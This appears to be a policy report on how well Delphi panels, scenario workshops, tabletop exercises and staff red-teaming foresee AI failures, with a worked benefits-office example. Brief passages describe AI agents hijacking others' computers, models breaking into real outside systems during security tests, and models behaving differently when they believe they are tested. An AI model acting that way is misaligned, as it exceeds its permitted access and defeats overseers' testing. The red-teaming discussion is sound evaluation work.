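The students' opinions of the methods are a poor guide to accuracy. They rated nominal groups best on most points and Delphi lower, apparently because people like talking to each other. The Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their results. Members of ordinary meetings rated their cooperation highly but had the least confidence in their answers. An organiser who relied on feedback forms would choose a method with discussion. In this experiment, that would have made little difference to accuracy, since nominal groups were only 0.3 points behind Delphi.

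### Japan's half-century of forecasts

Laboratory tests of Delphi use questions whose answers are in an almanac, but governments use it for questions about the next 30 years. The best record of how answers to such long-range questions turn out comes from Japan, which has surveyed experts about future science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, calls Japan the only country with an unbroken series of this kind. NISTEP (2024), the government institute that runs the surveys, lists about 836 topics reaching as far as 2055 in its call for answers to the twelfth.

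Expert committees write the topics, which are short statements such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". In the first five surveys, between 1,300 and 2,500 specialists judged how important each topic was and when it would come true. They then saw a summary of the group's answers and answered again. The median year became the forecast.

For the ninth survey, in 2009, twelve expert panels reviewed the topics from the first five surveys and judged about 70% of them fully or partially realised. Yokoo, who works at the institute, takes this as a sign of the surveys' reliability. The figure is respectable for forecasts that reached up to 30 years ahead, but it is a looser measure than accuracy.

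The panels did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to pin down when a technology arrives. A topic forecast for 1987 would therefore count as a success if it came true in 2008. Some forecast dates moved later with every survey. In 1977, experts expected that techniques to stop cancer from spreading would exist by 1993. Later surveys moved the date to 1999 or 2003, then 2002 or 2005, then 2007 or 2011. Experts in the ninth survey expected general clinical use by 2032.

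Other forecasts were much too late. Experts in the sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Shortly after they responded, scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Yokoo attributes misses like this to the method, because a median hides the forecasts of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

### How partial credit raises the score

Partial realisation is a broad category, covering topics that had come true in part, or from some points of view but not others. All thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that Yokoo lists as arriving more than five years early belong to it. They include space tourism around the earth and artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process. The experts had expected the latter in 2017, but the panels marked it as partially realised by the end of 2009, almost 13 years before ChatGPT. If a department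 marked its own AI forecasts this way, "the tool will make decisions faster and fairer" would count as partially realised even if decisions had become faster but less fair.

The panels worked for the programme whose record they judged, and they already knew what had happened, which makes a vague forecast easier to match with events. They were probably not trying to flatter anyone, because the forecasts were decades old. As with a risk register, it would have been safer to write down at the start what would count as a correct forecast.

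The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, published the figures for each survey about 20 years later, in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*.

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
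| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

With partial credit, the 1992 survey scores 68%, slightly better than the first one's 64%. Without it, the score falls from 28% to 10%.

The questions changed, so that fall does not show that Japanese experts became worse at forecasting. Later surveys had a larger share of topics about understanding something or about a technology coming into wide use. Wide use depends on how society develops and has no clear end point, so assessors often choose "partially". Experts also made fewer short-term forecasts, which fell from about 24% of topics in the first survey to under 2% in the fifth. Many of the fifth survey's topics were not due by 2009, so it was too early to call them wrong.

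A second assessment gave almost the same result, with about 70% of topics realised in full or in part. For its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), which NISTEP commissioned, the institute examined 1,596 topics. Most came from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, and 147 were from 1992 and the earlier panels had marked them as not realised. Its staff first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then put the unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts. People with experience of foresight work made the final judgements. Looking for documents is better than asking a panel, but the category of partial realisation was as wide as before.

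Niyazov, Maibakh, Sukharev and colleagues at HSE University in Moscow checked 167 transport topics from the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys in *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (2026). HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* reports that only about 25% of the forecasts were accurate. The subject explains part of the gap between this and the 70% figure, since transport also did badly in the Japanese assessment. The rest probably comes from stricter scoring.

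The transport forecasts were least accurate for technologies in the middle of their development, around the time of first practical use. Government offices tend to buy AI tools at about this stage. Forecasts about early research and the spread of established technology were much more accurate. One of the researchers suggests that experts struggle to tell which of several similar products will win in the market, as with battery and hydrogen cars.

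All these scores come closest to measuring precision, the share of listed items that came true. The first five surveys all showed good foresight by including network services such as online reservations and shopping, though nobody used the word "internet". But there is no count of the important technologies that nobody listed, and no comparison with what a well-read person would have guessed without a survey.

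The forecasts may also have helped to bring about the developments they predicted. NISTEP says that the surveys provide evidence for Japan's science and technology plans, and topics that never came true had lower importance ratings, on average, than the others. Experts may have been good at recognising what mattered, or the government may have funded what they named. A forecast of an AI failure would have the opposite effect, because a department that believed it would try to prevent the failure. Researchers are also usually working hard to achieve the topics in the Japanese surveys, whereas nobody is trying to make a summary tool leave out a patient's dialysis. A 70% success rate for hoped-for inventions is therefore weak evidence of how well a panel would foresee accidents.

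### What the second round adds, and who should answer

Delphi differs from an ordinary survey in having a repeat round, so that round ought to improve the answers. Evidence from national surveys is mixed even on whether it brings people's answers closer together.

*The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba) found that a repeat round in Japan's tenth survey moved the median date in about a fifth of the topics, usually two or three years later. In about half the topics, the range of answers narrowed to around five years. But *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025) compared five national surveys from Japan, Germany, the UK and Russia and found that answers in most cases varied more in the second round than in the first. The experts' ratings of importance also shifted systematically between rounds. Both findings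 may hold, because a group can move closer on dates and further apart on importance.

Eve's colleagues showed that narrower answers are not better. The transport forecasts were right 26.4% of the time after the first round and 23.4% after the second. Niyazov and colleagues had 647 observations in all, so the three-point drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the gain that the second round is meant to produce. Maibakh, one of the researchers, suggests replacing that round with a session in which experts discuss why they disagree. This is close to IDEA, and the laboratory results give no reason to expect it to do much worse.

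The choice of respondents may also matter. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, examined Japan's fifth survey, whose respondents included both specialists and people who knew less about each field. They concluded that the survey would be more reliable if only experts answered. But they wrote five years after the survey, when almost none of its forecasts had come due, so they can't have checked many answers against what happened.

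The conclusion still allows for caseworkers on a panel about an AI tool, because no one is an expert on every question about it. The organiser could ask members to skip the questions they know nothing about.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasting methods and found that expert judgement was best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. The benefits office should therefore learn more by asking whether omissions will pass 5% by the end of January than by asking what year the tool will become safe.

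### What 272 AI experts expect

The largest recent Delphi study about AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered world-scale risks. Its 272 experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. Between September and November 2025 they answered three rounds of questions about 24 types of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. In the second and third rounds they saw charts of the group's ratings and one another's anonymous comments. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

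For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm during the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming they would add practical, cost-effective ones. Without new safeguards, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. With the practical safeguards, five risks were still above 10% and none was below 5%.

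Researchers can check these figures after 2030. The experts gave 18 risks a probability of at least 10% and six a probability of at least 5%, which adds up to at least 2.1. If the experts are well calibrated and nobody adds safeguards, about two of the 24 risks should, on average, reach the catastrophic level by late 2030. This average holds even if disasters tend to occur together, though one event could count under two headings because the categories overlap. If none happened, the figures would look too high, but a single five-year period isn't enough evidence to be sure.

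Saeri and colleagues write that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and they give several reasons for caution. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Worried people may also be more willing to answer a survey about AI risk. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, as Kondo and Hiromatsu would advise, but people may be especially anxious about the danger they study. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

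The order of the risks is less firm than it looks in a ranked list. The five rated most severe, including dangerous AI capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and false information, all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

A benefits office can learn very little about its own tool from these results. The experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards, but the office can't calculate from that what share of its summaries will contain an invented date. Borrowing the severity ranking would be even worse, because overreliance and unsafe use, the category that would include caseworkers who stop opening the originals, came 20th of 24. That may be fair for a list of threats to the whole world, but the same habit came top in the office's own hazard analysis.

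When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance came eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may come to mind more easily than others, or that the severity scale may miss part of what concerns people. A department that runs a panel could ask experts both to rate severity and to choose the risks that worry them most, then look at the risks whose rank differs most between the two lists.

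The panel included people from government, but members needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A benefits team leader or a custody sergeant would not normally have qualified, so the study can't show what people who run services would foresee.

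A government could test the accuracy of a Delphi panel fairly cheaply. Before giving the same summary tool to 30 offices, it could ask one caseworker in each to estimate how often the summaries will omit a medical fact, invent a date or be worse for letters in poor English. It would show everyone the answers and the reasons for them, then ask again. Three months later, staff would check a random sample of summaries against the letters. The government should keep the answers from both rounds to see whether the feedback made the second round more accurate than the plain average of the first. It could put the same questions to the supplier's engineers and check their answers too.

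## What do scenario workshops and tabletop exercises foresee?

Scenario workshops and tabletop exercises are based on ideas about what could happen, and events have since tested some of those ideas, for both AI and pandemics. Unlike Delphi panels, though, they mostly don't produce estimates that someone can later mark right or wrong.

### How the UK government built its AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) dates from 2023, when the office had to prepare material quickly for that November's AI Safety Summit. It consulted more than 70 experts from universities, companies and government. They began with 27 factors that were both important and hard to predict, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

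For each of five uncertainties, the team wrote down two extreme outcomes for 2030. These combine into 32 possible futures, too many for a workshop. To shorten the list, the team used morphological analysis, which meant checking all 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties and discarding any future with an incompatible pair. Ruling out a single pair removes 8 of the 32 futures. The full analysis left 13, and the experts voted for five that were diverse and interesting enough to use.

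The team then wrote a story for each one and scored it from 1 to 5 on the five uncertainties. A high score for access means many developers can obtain the best systems.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source agents make discoveries and do serious harm | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Big firms' narrow systems replace workers, and the public objects | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
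| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems spread, and crime rises | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company launches a system that can do almost anything | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress slows and investors leave | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The experts had judged that high capability fits best with less safe systems, and low capability with open access, but voting for variety produced some scenarios that depart from these judgments. Knife's Edge combines the highest capability with a safety score of 4, and AI Disappoints combines the lowest capability with tightly controlled access. The story for AI Disappoints also has open-source developers catching up, which seems inconsistent with its access score of 1.

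The team also left new UK government policy out of the scenarios, so that departments could test their own ideas against each one, and excluded mostly pleasant futures. Because the government was bound to introduce new policy before 2030, none of the five scenarios could come true as written. As in the 2026 edition, the team does not estimate how likely the scenarios are.

### The 2026 update

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the whole set of scenarios, with help from the science department and the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body. It kept the method but separated job losses from general use, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. The thirteen departments and agencies listed as taking part in the workshops include the Treasury, the Home Office and the health department, but not DWP.

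An annex compares the old scenarios with the new ones. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn because the team now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint outright, even if the most advanced abilities take longer to arrive. AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy, and its score for use rose from 3 to 5 because large-scale job losses require many firms to adopt AI. The Wild West became Open Frontier, with its capability score cut from 3 to 1 to show a slowdown. Knife's Edge absorbed Unpredictable Advanced AI and became Take-Off, with its safety score cut from 4 to 1. Augmented Growth, in which AI mostly helps workers and allies agree on safety standards, is new and gives a more balanced picture of risks and benefits.

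Two of these changes brought the set closer to what the experts had said in 2023. Take-Off now pairs very capable systems with poor safety, and Slow Burn has more open access than AI Disappoints did. (The annex puts the new access score at 2, while the scenario itself gives 3, so anyone scoring the set in 2030 will have to choose.)

### Fifteen turning points for 2025

Each scenario in the 2023 set lists events in 2025 that would lead to it, which is unusual for scenarios. Since 2025 is over, all 15 events can be checked against what happened.

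| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict cuts chip supplies, and only big labs can afford the rest | No |
| | Open-source researchers respond with useful systems that need less computing power | Partly: DeepSeek's cheap model, though export controls limited its chips, not war |
| | Hostile groups are ready to use open-source breakthroughs at once | Partly: Chinese hackers automated a spying campaign, but with a closed model |
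| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data-centre shortages push developers towards narrow systems | No |
| | Specialised products earn more than general ones | No |
| | Lasting inflation leads firms to replace staff with AI | No clear evidence |
| AI "Wild West" | Tools for phishing and identity theft, built on open models, appear on the dark web | Yes, but criminals were already selling some in 2023 |
| | New social and shopping platforms launch with weak moderation | Partly: AI video apps such as OpenAI's Sora |
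| | Authoritarian states' AI products sell worldwide because they are cheap and good | Yes |
| Knife's Edge | A new architecture calms fears that progress is slowing | Partly: "reasoning" models did this, on the existing architecture |
| | Firms that help staff with AI outperform those that cut jobs | No clear evidence |
| | Competition between labs speeds up progress | Yes |
| | AI produces a major medical breakthrough, and the public warms to it | No |
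| AI Disappoints | An "AI bust" causes a brief financial crisis | No |
| | Media ridicule drives away investors and users | No |

Three of the 15 happened, four partly happened, and eight did not happen or left no clear evidence. That is a precision of 20%, or 47% if partial matches count in full. As with Japan's technology forecasts, the higher figure depends on how leniently the marker judges partial matches.

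A low figure is reasonable here because the turning points come from competing scenarios, which could not all come true. AI could hardly suffer a collapse in investment and advance rapidly in the same year. Two of the three successes described developments already under way in 2023, when competition between labs was driving progress and criminal chatbots such as WormGPT went on sale that summer. The line about authoritarian states showed real foresight. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of Western costs, and China has since taken the lead in models that anyone can download.

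The text is dated January 2024, but the government published it in April 2025, after DeepSeek's release. It still describes GPT-4 and Google's Bard as leading systems, so probably nobody rewrote the prediction afterwards. A copy published in 2024 would have shown whether anyone did.

The list also missed an important change in US government policy, which moved in 2025 from emphasizing safety to emphasizing growth. None of its 15 turning points concerns US policy, although the team had excluded only British policy.

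### Where the range was too narrow

The lower end of the 2023 range for AI capability was too low. In the AI Disappoints scenario, systems in 2030 still struggle with tasks that have several steps, and usually need close human oversight. By February 2026, according to METR, a testing organisation cited by the Government Office for Science, the best models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a person 12 hours, compared with tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024.

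The top of the range has held up better. The system in Knife's Edge can work on one task for days or weeks by 2030. "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) describes dozens of AI agents that wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days under one researcher. This was a team of agents working on a precisely defined problem, but it came about three years before the scenario's date.

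The 2023 team saw visits to ChatGPT's website fall for three months in a row that year, and it gave two of the five scenarios a low score of 2 for use. "DevDay 2026 Recap" (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. In the new set of scenarios, even the lowest adoption score means that people and businesses use AI regularly. The two low-use scenarios were less accurate about people than about businesses, because only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did.

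In the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents pursue their goals even when this causes damage, and some hijack other people's data and computers. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The scenario correctly predicted this behaviour, but in the late 2020s and from open-source systems with few safeguards, rather than in 2026 from a leading lab's models.

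Knife's Edge raises the worry that an AI system might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Nearly the reverse happened in Anthropic's cases, where models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real. Either way, a model's belief about whether it is in a test affects what it does, and the 2023 team was right to raise this with policymakers.

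The 2023 set also contains ten "wildcards", which the team considered possible but not likely by 2030. These are the closest it comes to giving probabilities. They included three developments: an AI that improves itself until it surpasses all humans, a movement to protect AI systems' interests, and people becoming less sociable because AI meets their social needs. By 2026 the team had moved much of this into the main scenarios. In Take-Off, AI improves itself rapidly and people argue for AI rights. Even in Slow Burn, the mildest future, young people depend on AI companions. The team hasn't said that these developments are now likely, but it evidently no longer considers them remote.

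The new set may already have the same problem at the low end. Its lowest capability score describes systems in 2030 that help with scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on their own. Less than four months after publication, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate answers. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

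Slow Burn still describes other work fairly well. "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research and found that none met the standard it expects of staff. The models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. People using the scenarios in 2027 should probably treat Slow Burn as a description of the present in some fields rather than a cautious guess about 2030.

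### What departments do with the scenarios

The Government Office for Science suggests three exercises. In backcasting, a team picks the future it wants and works out the steps that lead there. In stress testing, it asks how a policy would fare in each of the five futures. In the third, it tests plans against three kinds of shock: a policy that fails, a trend that stops, and an event nobody expected.

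The benefits office could easily think of one of each. The rule that caseworkers check the original letter might fail, the supplier might stop maintaining the model, and a court might rule that claimants can refuse to have AI read their letters. The shocks are probably more useful to a small office than the scenarios, because they start from its own plans and don't require it to imagine the world in 2030.

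The scenarios could mislead the caseworkers about timing. People who approve AI recommendations without really checking them appear mainly in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the scenarios with the most disruptive AI. A team that saw the problem there might not expect it until 2030, but caseworkers could stop opening the original documents by next spring with the tool they have now.

The scenarios are deliberately broad, and departments are invited to write versions for their own policy areas. The health department did this with three of the five futures (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off), extending each further into the future. It looked at the effects on patients, staff, the health and care systems and equality, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to find out whether the stories were credible and complete.

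The published case study explains this method but lists none of the risks or points of failure that the exercise identified. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the exercise foresaw failures, and a hospital manager can't use its findings. Publishing even a short list would make both possible.

In choosing its three futures, the department assumed AI would be highly capable, which looks sensible given the progress since. But it dropped Open Frontier, in which criminals use freely available models to attack faster than organisations can defend themselves. That seems a strange omission, since hospitals have already suffered serious cyberattacks. The department did keep security as one of its uncertainties, and Take-Off has plenty of danger, but that danger comes mainly from the AI system itself.

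### Exercises with Canadian and American officials

On 26 March 2025 about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day to discuss AI and national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The hosts were Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the discussion.

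The organisers built their scenarios from three questions: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They chose five futures for 2030 that showed neglected risks.

| Scenario | Main danger |
|---|---|
| AI stalls near today's level | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| Advanced AI, short of human level, spreads everywhere | People gradually lose their say in decisions |
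| Several countries or firms control superintelligent systems | War between them |
| One country or firm controls a superintelligent system | Global tyranny |
| Nobody controls the superintelligent system | Human extinction |

The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including the possibility of human-level or superhuman AI within five years. The report recommends "no regrets" actions, which help in most futures, such as monitoring AI incidents and keeping physical copies of essential information. It also recommends "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one future, such as a way to stop anyone in the world from building an uncontrollable system. Planners usually carry out the "no regrets" actions and only draw up the "necessary bets", but Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the stakes justify starting on both.

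It is hard to tell how much of this the officials foresaw themselves. They received the scenarios in a background paper before the workshop, and the published descriptions are adapted from that paper. The host could also draw on the Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), which had already warned of unexpected leaps in capability and "moments of strategic surprise". A better test would have asked participants to list the dangers they foresaw, once before reading the paper and again at the end of the day.

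The workshop has had some influence on the debate, though the examples found are a citation and further scenarios, not changes in policy. A commentary from the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, uses the workshop to argue that Canada should plan for human-level AI even though it won't build any. It says the workshop concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. This omits the original words "full range" and "possibility", so a scenario that the organisers picked to stretch people's thinking reads more like a forecast. Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, helped to run the Ottawa workshop. Its *Foresight on AI* (2026) sets out four scenarios of its own and also stresses that they are not predictions.

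The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran exercises closer to daily operations. In June 2024 it brought more than 50 specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour tabletop exercise about a security incident involving an AI system. That September it held a second exercise, about an incident in the financial sector, at Scale AI's San Francisco headquarters.

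In January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on both exercises. It explains what companies can voluntarily tell the government about an AI-related incident and how the agency will use that information. The playbook will have helped if companies report the next incident sooner and with more useful detail.

The Canadian workshop and the American tabletops drew mostly on specialists in security or AI, and did not ask the people who run a public service how AI might fail in it. A benefits manager can therefore learn more from them about the format of an exercise than about what her own staff would foresee.

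### What a good story does to a probability

Scenario workshops may make officials worse at judging how likely something is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and tried scenario exercises on some of them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists to imagine in detail the different ways the future of Canada or Japan could unfold. Afterwards they gave many of the outcomes higher probabilities, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

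The exercise did not make the forecasts more accurate. It most affected the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea, mostly rejected the stories that didn't suit them. A workshop of open-minded officials could therefore be especially likely to be swayed by such stories without forecasting more accurately.

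Scenarios can make an event seem more likely, and psychologists call one cause unpacking. Suppose the benefits office asks its caseworkers for the chance that the summary tool will be switched off by December, and they say 10%. It then asks about four stories, each with a different main reason for switching it off. The caseworkers give 6% to the supplier's bankruptcy, 5% to a court case, 5% to a data leak and 8% to a scandal over stopped payments. Only one of these can be the main reason, so the four chances should add up to no more than 10%, but they add up to 24%. Each story makes people think of evidence that the general question did not bring to mind.

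The 24% could be right, since the caseworkers may have said 10% only because they had forgotten about court cases. Facilitators can check whether the stories inflated the numbers by also asking for the probabilities of stories in which the tool is still running in December. If the probabilities for the two sets of stories add up to 130%, at least some of them must be too high.

Adding detail to a scenario can also make it seem more likely. In a study that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters judged how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the US and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together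 can't be more likely than one of them alone.

A scenario is a chain of events. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 17% chance of happening (0.7⁵). But most readers find the story more convincing with each added step, because the step explains how the ending comes about.

Other experiments found potentially useful effects. In 1993 the management researcher Paul Schoemaker reported that students who worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) tested scenarios on freight transport experts who were judging long-term investments. The experts favored an investment more after seeing a future in which it did well, and less after seeing one in which it did badly. They also came to prefer options that could be changed later.

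Wider ranges help overconfident people, so a workshop that made the officials in the NATO survey less confident would help. For rare events, though, pushing estimates towards the middle does harm. If an official correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 2% and a vivid scenario moves her estimate to 20%, her expected Brier score worsens from about 0.02 to 0.05, and she may spend money on the wrong risk.

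An office that wants both probabilities and scenarios should collect the probabilities before the workshop and keep them. It can use the scenarios to add to its list of failures and to look for plans that work in several futures. Staff who want to revise a probability afterwards should say what they learned that justifies the change, such as that the contract has no exit clause. Having spent an hour imagining a failure is not a good reason to raise its probability.

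### Two pandemics on paper

The best evidence on tabletop exercises comes from governments that rehearsed a pandemic shortly before they had a real one. In October 2016, Public Health England ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day exercise with about 950 people from ministries, the devolved governments, the NHS and local emergency services. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

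After Exercise Cygnus in 2016, Public Health England concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Local officials doubted that social care could look after the patients hospitals planned to move out to free beds. In the spring of 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes in a month, many of them without a Covid test. The exercise had exposed the weak point, though the concern in 2016 was mainly about capacity and not about patients carrying the infection into the homes.

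Exercise Cygnus did not cover the decisions that dominated 2020. It was set in the seventh week of a flu pandemic, when the aim is no longer to stop the virus spreading, so the players did not have to decide on mass testing, contact tracing or a national lockdown. The scenario followed the flu-based planning that the Covid-19 Inquiry later criticised.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, came closer. Officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Among other things, they asked for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been in contact with a patient, and a briefing on how South Korea had handled its 2015 MERS outbreak. South Korea rebuilt its testing and tracing system after that outbreak, and the system became a model for other countries in 2020. British officials had asked some of the right questions, but Exercise Alice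 had far less effect on the country's plans.

The follow-up to Cygnus was poor. The exercise produced 22 lessons, but officials had completed work on only eight when the Covid pandemic began, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. The work did produce a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. The public couldn't press for the rest because the government did not publish the report until October 2020, five months after *The Guardian* had obtained a copy.

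The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, took place even closer to the Covid pandemic. The US health department ran it from January to August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and many hospitals and local health departments. In the scenario, tourists bring a new influenza virus home from China, 110 million Americans fall ill, and 586,000 die. Official US deaths from Covid passed 586,000 in May 2021, but this was a coincidence, since the planners chose the figure to make the exercise severe.

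*The New York Times* published the draft findings in March 2020. Federal agencies had been unsure who was in charge. States didn't know how or whom to ask for supplies, and the country couldn't make enough masks and other protective equipment. Cities and states made their own decisions about closing schools. All of these problems occurred again within months.

Crimson Contagion did not prepare the government for its first big failure in the COVID-19 pandemic, which was not finding the cases. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, so the virus spread for weeks while few people could get a test. The exercise's main session, in August 2019, had started with a simulated virus already established in the US.

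The government had little time to act on the findings before the first American case in January 2020. President Trump signed an order in September 2019 to improve flu vaccine production, but it did not address masks or who was in charge.

Both exercises are famous because a pandemic followed, so they may make tabletops look better at prediction than they are. Their findings about organisations, such as confused responsibilities and overstretched care homes, still held when a different virus arrived. Anything that depended on the assumed disease or the day the scenario began was less reliable. Exercises of this kind seem better at finding weaknesses in a response than at foreseeing the event that will expose them.

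That is encouraging for AI, where nobody can be sure which failure will come next. If an office learns in a rehearsal that no one is allowed to suspend the summary tool, it can give someone that authority, which will help whether the tool invents dates, leaks data or stops working.

A better exercise would begin before anyone has noticed that the tool is leaving things out, because noticing is the hardest part. It would start on an ordinary day, with one odd appeal in each of three teams and a phone call from a welfare adviser. The organiser would wait to see whether anyone connected them, and how many more claimants had lost money by the time someone did. Most organisers would instead begin with the newspaper story about the claimant on dialysis, because that is when the office has to act.

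## What do domain staff find when they test an AI system themselves?

A tabletop exercise tests an office's response to a failure the organiser has made up, whereas in a red-team exercise the failures come from the system itself. The term comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the attacker. Staff who test a tool for their own service seldom need to do that, because most claimants who confuse a summary tool will do so by accident. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 workshop whose organisers likewise told participants to use the models as well-meaning clinicians would, and to report any answer that could harm a patient.

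### A morning of awkward letters

The benefits office would first choose one task, most obviously summarising letters. The supplier would set up a copy of the tool with no connection to live case files, and staff would test it with letters they had written from made-up claimants. That way, no mistake could affect a real person, and nobody's medical history would leave the office.

Balazadeh and colleagues started with a warm-up for people who had never used a chatbot. A clinician in each group then described an ordinary working day, and the group discussed where an AI tool might fit into it. The office could do the same by asking a caseworker to talk through last Tuesday's post.

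Eight caseworkers spend the morning writing the kind of letter they dread receiving. Some letters mention an illness late in the text or give vague dates, and some come in pairs that differ only in the quality of the English.

For every faulty summary, they fill in a short form that records what the letter said, what the summary said, and what a busy colleague might do wrong as a result. The form comes with a rubric, which is written criteria for what counts as a failure and how serious it is. Without a rubric, some people will report clumsy phrasing while others fail to report a missing date.

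Suppose the caseworkers write 60 letters and the system gives a faulty summary of 21 of them. The organiser merges reports of the same fault, then runs one letter for each fault five more times, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time.

| Fault | Reports | What could follow | Severity (1 to 4) | Recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out an illness mentioned late in the letter | 8 | Payments stop | 4 | 4 of 5 |
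| Turns a vague time into an exact date | 6 | The office rejects an appeal as late | 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Misunderstands a letter in poor English | 4 | The office decides the wrong question | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Gets the claimant's title wrong | 3 | Annoyance | 1 | 5 of 5 |

The office now has 21 findings but only four kinds of fault. The number of reports is weak evidence of how important a fault is, or even how often it occurs. Eight people may have reported missing illnesses because someone called across the room that she had found a case, and the others went looking for more.

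Merging can also hide a problem. The tool may have left out an illness mentioned in some of the letters in poor English too. If the organiser files those under missing illnesses, the office will never learn that the tool serves some claimants worse than others. Recording the fault and the type of letter in separate columns is safer.

The paired letters are included because some faults can't be seen in a single output. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts that led ChatGPT to invent life stories for fictional patients. It gave a white patient a supportive husband, two children and a love of gardening, while it gave a Black patient a divorce, an empty home and strained relations with his family. A reviewer caught the pattern only by comparing the stories, because either would seem plausible on its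 own.

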